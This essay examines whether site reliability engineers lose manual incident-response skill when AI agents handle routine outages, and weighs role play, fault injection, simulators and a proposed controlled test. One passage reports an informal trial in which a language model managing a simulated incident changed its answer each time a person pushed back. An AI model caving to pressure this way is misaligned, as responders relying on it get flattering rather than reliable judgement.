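Google's white paper argues against preserving manual skills that cannot keep up with the number of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to spend their time setting limits on what agents can do, choosing the verified examples used to test them, and governing their behaviour.

Alex Palcuie, who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, worries that engineers may not learn from incidents that Claude solves. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the faulty code and suggests undoing a release, the engineer approves, and the errors stop. He thinks senior responders are good because they have been through painful outages and watched other people debug. He worries that junior engineers who never handle easy incidents may misjudge how to respond to a big one. He says he hasn't resolved this problem,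 and he doesn't recommend any drills. He also admits that since January he has been asking Claude before he opens his own dashboards.

According to InfoQ, the Uptime Labs discussion concluded that companies may need to invest more in practice, including simulations and deliberate fault injection, as agents take over routine work.

Most of these people have something to sell. Google sells the models behind its agents, and Uptime Labs sells simulated incidents. Rootly, which also took part in the discussion, earns money from both agents and drills. Its sponsor entry at USENIX advertises an "AI SRE copilot", and Kalache (2026) announced in *Introducing Rootly Academy* that Rootly's customers could also get Uptime Labs' drills. Palcuie's worry is a little more credible because his employer benefits when engineers rely on Claude.

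### What Google's design still asks of people

Google's claim concerns only the skills behind "low-level mitigation". If Actus can safely drain traffic from a location, few engineers need to remember the command. But in the same white paper, people still do work that depends on knowing how systems fail.

Engineers take over the incidents that AI Operator cannot resolve. They can also pause every agent by pressing the Red Button, which the white paper says is for "catastrophic, complex outages". They would then have to do the agents' work by hand while much was failing, and might still need low-level skills to do it.

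Engineers also verify the Gold data that Google uses to judge its agents, a task that is harder for someone who has never handled a similar incident. The agents also depend on human practice, since AI Operator follows examples of how experts investigated past incidents. Google's software reconstructs these examples from engineers' chat messages, notes and commands. As agents take over more incidents, engineers will produce fewer new examples. Google could use the agents' own records instead, but it would then be judging the agents partly against their own work.

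Google's principles for SRE agents, which Malesevic and Heiser published separately, require business continuity plans to cover AI failures. They also require each agent to have "well-defined backup options (automated or manual)", but a manual backup is useful only if somebody can still carry it out.

The white paper describes no training for these duties. An interviewer on Google's podcast asked Matt Zelesko, who leads the company's SRE teams, how engineers could keep their skills sharp when a machine might hand control back to someone with no experience of the problem. Zelesko replied that they should retain knowledge of the infrastructure, perhaps a few levels of abstraction higher, and that AI could help by teaching them the architecture. He wants SREs to become broader generalists and expects them to be on call "a lot less".

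Broad knowledge is valuable when many services share the same platforms, as at Google. But only people who knew the details of two particular systems could make sense of Cloudflare's intermittent errors. Engineers could learn such details from an agent if they ask before an outage and the agent has the information.

In *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of its first SRE book, Google preferred autonomous systems to both manual operation and ordinary automation. But the same book also recommends regular drills for experienced engineers as well as new ones.

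### Can a company afford manual response?

Google has good reason to want fewer people working on incidents, because it expects AI to help developers make up to four times as many changes and wants to hold the cost of operations steady.

If a team of eight engineers handles 40 incidents a month, the work takes 240 hours at Google's estimate of six hours per incident, including follow-up. A quarter of the team's time is 320 hours if each engineer works 160 hours a month, so the work fits within that share. If incidents quadrupled along with the changes, they would take 960 hours, and the company would need 24 engineers to stay within the same share. Better testing could make each change less likely to fail, but even if it halved the failure rate, the incidents would take 480 hours.

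Google is right that people can't handle every incident by hand if the number grows like this. But the time needed for practice doesn't rise with the number of incidents. If eight engineers each do an hour of drills a week, the team spends about 35 hours a month on practice, whether it has 40 incidents or 160.

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants engineers to keep all the routine work. An article published by USENIX, which runs the SREcon conference, calls SREs' role as a buffer for toil "a set of training wheels" that they should hurry to remove. Palcuie hopes that agents will handle the obvious rollbacks so that engineers can prevent whole classes of incident. The dispute is over whether engineers need anything to replace the experience they lose.

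### Would a few experts be enough?

A company could keep a small group of experts in practice and let everyone else depend on the agents. Google has had a similar group, the "SRE for SRE" team, where Palcuie used to work. It helps when an outage is so bad that even other SREs want support.

Each person gets more practice in a smaller group. If an agent leaves four incidents a month for people, eight engineers would each handle one every two months, while four experts would each handle one a month. Palcuie gives another argument for small rotations and traces it to Google's SRE book. If 50 or 100 senior engineers each went on call about once a year, they would have little reason to fix the faults behind their pages. Members of a small team fix them because they don't want the same page again. He worries that agents will weaken this incentive by sparing the team repeated pages.

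A company risks depending on very few people. *Fewer, happier incident heroes*, a blog post on incident response, describes companies where a few long-serving engineers with access to all the key systems help with almost every incident. Few others learn to respond without them. When one leaves, the rest have more to do, so more of them leave, and the company has to learn incident response again.

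Covering every hour also takes more experts than it might seem. According to Great Circle (2018), Google paid engineers 33% of their normal rate for out-of-hours duty with a 30-minute response time and 66% for a five-minute one. It expected managers to keep this pay below 15% of anyone's salary, to prevent burnout. Under that limit, keeping one person on call for the 128 hours a week outside a 40-hour working week would take about seven people at the slower response time and 14 at the faster one. A second site in another time zone would reduce these numbers, because more of the hours would fall within somebody's working day.

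Kalache interviews Hamed Silatani, the chief executive of Uptime Labs, in *Every pilot is ready for engine failure*. Silatani argues that even if only one incident still needs a person, a company has to train everyone, because nobody knows when that incident will come. This goes too far. The company needs a prepared person on each shift and a way to reach experts quickly, and engineers who never go on call need much less training.

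Experts can't replace the engineer who responds first. If they take half an hour to arrive, that engineer has to limit the harm in the meantime without making the outage worse. Large outages also require people who know each of the affected systems. A sensible compromise is for every on-call engineer to practise containing failures in their own service, and for a smaller group to practise managing the response to large outages.

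*Fewer, happier incident heroes* suggests ways to stop a group of experts from taking over incident response. Unless users are badly affected, the experts should wait at least 10 or 20 minutes before joining an incident when they aren't on call. Afterwards they should write down what they did and use it to train the on-call rotation. Managers should reward senior engineers whose rotations succeed without them.

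### Talking through an outage

The simplest drill at Google is a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer acts as game master and picks two colleagues to play the primary and secondary engineers on call. The players respond to an imaginary page by saying what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see. Google recommends a weekly session, in which the players spend 30 to 60 minutes looking for the cause.

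The scenario is often a real past outage at the company that newer colleagues missed and longer-serving ones have forgotten. It can also be an imagined failure in a feature that is about to launch, so that nobody has an advantage. The game master plays the other teams the players call for help.

In role play, an engineer practises choosing what to check next and explaining their reasoning, and the rest of the team learns by watching. It needs no special equipment, but it takes an hour of everyone's time and somebody has to prepare a good scenario.

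The weakness of role play is that the system behaves as the game master believes it would. In one of the STELLA cases, a team was sure that installing a test server could not affect its other machines. A game master from that team would have told the players the same thing. Role play therefore spreads knowledge that somebody already has, but it can't reveal an interaction nobody knows about.

Google also advises game masters to steer stuck players away from false leads. This keeps the session moving but removes some of the difficulty of a novel outage. A team that wants to practise abandoning a wrong explanation should let players follow one for a while.

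Google's teams also have less demanding ways to learn. Some run reading clubs in which engineers discuss a postmortem with its author. Google also recommends regular talks on upcoming changes to a service, so that experienced engineers don't rely on outdated knowledge.

### Breaking a system on purpose

An exercise on real software can surprise even the person who designed it. Google suggests taking one copy of a service out of live traffic, or borrowing a full test version, and sending it artificial requests that resemble the usual load. Senior engineers then introduce a fault, such as a memory leak or a storage bottleneck, and trainees find and repair it with the monitoring tools they would use in a real incident.

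Google's Search SREs run a quarterly exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before damaging parts of the system, participants discuss which measurements might change, predict how the system will react, and explain why. They then damage it and compare the results with their predictions.

Repairing a deliberately damaged copy of the system is probably the best exercise for learning how it works. It trains the ability AWS's engineers needed to realise that restarting DWFM would not help unless they also held back new work. It also exposes mistaken beliefs about the system when no users are waiting for a fix, and Google says the exercise regularly turns up new bugs. It mainly requires a realistic copy of the system and the time of people who know the system well enough to damage it in useful ways.

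Chaos engineering means deliberately injecting faults, often into a live system, to see whether it keeps working. It mainly tests the software, so engineers may learn very little if the service recovers automatically and nobody looks at how. The team could ask them to predict what will happen first, as the Search SREs do. Faults in a live system can harm users, so the team also needs strict limits and a quick way to stop the test.

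Live exercises, often called game days, involve more people. Google holds an annual company-wide event called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Training), which tests infrastructure and individual services over several days with theoretical and practical drills. Large exercises can reveal problems that a single team would miss, such as a backup tool that nobody has permission to use. They are also a good time to switch off the incident agent and see which company procedures depend on it.

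Few engineers get to take part in such exercises often. At his previous employer, the trading company IG Group, Silatani managed at best one a month for a thousand engineers. If each exercise involved ten people, an engineer could expect to take part about once every eight years.

### Practising in a fictional company

Simulators are meant to make drills easier to schedule. In Rootly Academy, which uses Uptime Labs' simulator, an engineer or a team works through an incident at a fictional company for 15 to 30 minutes. AI characters play customers, managers and other teams. Experienced incident commanders then spend five to ten minutes discussing what went well.

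Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Uptime Labs* (2025) explains the method, known as a staged world. Researchers developed it in the early 1980s to draw out the expertise of nuclear control room operators. Designers build in the difficulties of real incidents, such as fixation on a first hypothesis or a choice where every option has a drawback. The drills have no single correct solution. Two people at Adaptive Capacity Labs, including the author, disclose that they advise Uptime Labs.

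Silatani asked a language model to manage a simulated incident and gave it one such dilemma, in which it had to choose between waiting for a supplier to repair a data centre and moving the service to another one. The model had done well until then, but for ten minutes it changed its answer each time he argued against it. This was an informal trial of one unnamed model by someone who was trying to sway it, but it suggests that companies could use the same drills to test their agents.

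Another advantage of simulated incidents is that people can record them fully, whereas real incidents rarely leave as much detail about what the responders did. *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques* (Nash, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which engineers studied the chat transcripts, videos and analysts' notes from an exercise.

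The fictional system is also the simulator's main limitation. Adaptive Capacity Labs says the system doesn't have to resemble the engineer's own, as long as the drill requires the same kind of thinking. That is reasonable for communication, coordination and decisions under uncertainty. But Silatani himself treats knowledge of one's own environment as a separate skill, learned by working in it. A drill on a fictional shop can't teach engineers that customers will be unable to sign in if an obscure server at their own company fails.

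Silatani compares his product to the flight simulators that prepare pilots for an engine failure most of them will never experience. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a flight simulator reproduces a particular type of aircraft, while his product simulates a fictional company. A copy of the system the engineers run is closer to a flight simulator.

### Real incidents without the agent's answer

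Engineers also need practice on live incidents. Google advises keeping teams small enough that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter, because engineers who go longer between shifts can become overconfident or lose confidence. A team of the usual minimum size, eight engineers at one site or six at each of two sites, easily meets this standard.

The advice assumes that engineers work with the live system during their on-call shifts. If an agent closes 90% of incidents, an engineer can be on call for a week every month and still go a whole quarter without handling one. A team with an incident agent should therefore count the incidents each engineer has investigated as well as their shifts.

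A team can give its engineers more manual practice by keeping some incidents away from the agent. Suppose the agent would close 36 of the team's 40 incidents a month. Giving one in ten of those 36 back to people adds 3.6 incidents, nearly doubling the four they already handle. If each takes 20 minutes longer without the agent, users wait an extra 72 minutes a month in total. To limit the harm from these delays, the team should choose minor incidents during working hours. It should also favour faults that the engineer has not seen before on that service.

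The agent could stay on while an engineer practises manual response, providing backup as an experienced colleague does for a trainee at Google. It would investigate without showing its findings, which the engineer could open after an agreed time or as soon as the incident got worse.

When the agent investigates an incident, engineers can write down their own hypothesis before they read its conclusion. The screen would show the alert and the main graphs, then reveal the agent's diagnosis once the engineer had typed a sentence. This takes a minute or two. The nursing experiment is a good argument for this step, because people followed a wrong prediction despite evidence they could have judged correctly alone. But that study didn't test writing an answer first, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Engineers should skip the step when they can already see a safe way to stop the harm.

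A team can also compare its engineers' written hypotheses with the causes it later establishes, to see whether the engineers are getting better or worse at diagnosis.

Engineers can also keep the difficult part of a postmortem, explaining the causes, for themselves. Junior engineers probably learned more from that than from copying out the times. Palcuie finds that Claude is good at collecting the timeline but settles too quickly on a single cause and lacks context on the system's history. His team tells Claude to leave a note for a person wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat the document as official until people have resolved every note.

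Great Circle (2026) describes a "double bind" in which people become less practised and are also less aware of what is happening when they take over. All of this practice would address only the first problem. To prepare engineers for the second, some drills should start halfway through an incident, with a summary from an agent that has already failed.

The table shows roughly what these practices would cost a team of eight. The schedules are assumptions, and the times leave out preparation.

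| Practice | Assumed schedule | Engineers' time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | One hour a week for the whole team | 35 hours |
| Breaking a copy of the system | Three hours a quarter for the whole team | 8 hours |
| Simulator drills | One 40-minute session each per month | 5 hours |
| Routine incidents without the agent | 3.6 a month, one hour each | 4 hours |
| Writing a hypothesis first | Two minutes on each of four incidents | 8 minutes |

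The full programme takes about 52 hours, or 4% of the team's working time. If each of the 36 routine incidents would have taken an engineer one hour, the agent saves only 36 hours, which is less than the programme takes. At Google's estimate of six hours per incident, the agent saves 216 hours, which is more than enough for the programme. A team with little time should probably start with the quarterly exercise and the written hypotheses, because they exercise the team's knowledge of its own system and take relatively little time. It could hold the role play once a month.

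### Recommendations without results

The support for these practices comes mostly from experience. Google's chapters describe what its teams do and value but do not measure how the engineers performed afterwards. Rootly offers certificates and charts of each engineer's progress in the drills, but its announcement gives no evidence that trained engineers handle real outages better. In a sales document, Uptime Labs (2024) promises a shorter time to recovery.

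A company that introduces drills may also misread a rise in its incident count, which can be a sign that the training is working. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) points out that better-trained people declare more incidents because they start to use the formal process for problems they used to handle quietly.

The average duration can mislead in the other direction, by falling when nobody has become any faster. Suppose a team has ten two-hour incidents a month and, after training, also declares ten small problems that last 20 minutes each. The average falls from 120 minutes to 70.

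A controlled exercise avoids both problems because everyone faces the same incident. *Incident Groundhog Day* (Silatani, 2024) describes an experiment that looked for differences between responders by having 20 incident managers separately handle one simulated failure at a fictional online shop. A similar design could test how an agent affects a team's performance and whether drills help.

### A test a team could run

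The team would need a copy of its own system and two faults that no runbook or past incident covers. Each of its eight engineers would work on both faults alone, one with the agent and one without. A coin toss would decide which fault they investigated with the agent, and another would decide the order. Using the same fault twice would not work, because an engineer who has solved it already knows the answer.

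The first score is the time to a correct hypothesis. The engineer writes down each hypothesis as it occurs to them, and the clock stops at the first one that names both the faulty component and how it is failing. If there is none within an hour, the session ends and counts as unsolved. Judges should not know whether the engineer had the agent.

The second score is the number of unsafe actions. Before the test, the team would agree on what counts as unsafe, such as a command that cuts capacity below what users need, erases evidence or can't be undone. If an engineer approves an unsafe action the agent proposes, it counts against the engineer too. Without this score, someone who guesses quickly and restarts everything could look like the best responder.

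The team should run the test once with faults that the agent usually diagnoses correctly and again with faults that it usually gets wrong. The team can identify both kinds by having the agent try each fault several times beforehand. If eight engineers each do four sessions of up to an hour, the sessions take at most 32 engineer-hours, plus the considerable work of preparing the faults.

With eight people, the test can detect only large effects. If the agent made no difference, at least seven of the eight would still be faster with it about 3.5% of the time (9 chances in 256). A result of five out of eight would be very weak evidence that the agent makes people faster.

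Engineers will probably be faster with the agent when it is right, but the sessions without it matter more for the dispute over manual skill. If engineers working without the agent usually find the cause within the hour and rarely do anything unsafe, they have little need for extra drills, which would support Google's view. If they do worse with a mistaken agent than with none, the team should change how it presents the agent's conclusions, for example by asking engineers for a hypothesis first.

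To find out whether practice helps, the team could choose four of its eight engineers at random to start the drills now and have the other four start six months later. Just before the second group starts, all eight would face a new fault without the agent. If the drills had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four trained engineers would do better than all four of the others. If the result were less clear, the test would need more teams.

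Google has enough incidents that it has been able to A/B test the hypotheses its software offers to on-call engineers. It could get a much better answer by assigning drills to some teams and not to others in the same way, then comparing how well they handle the incidents that AI Operator leaves unresolved.
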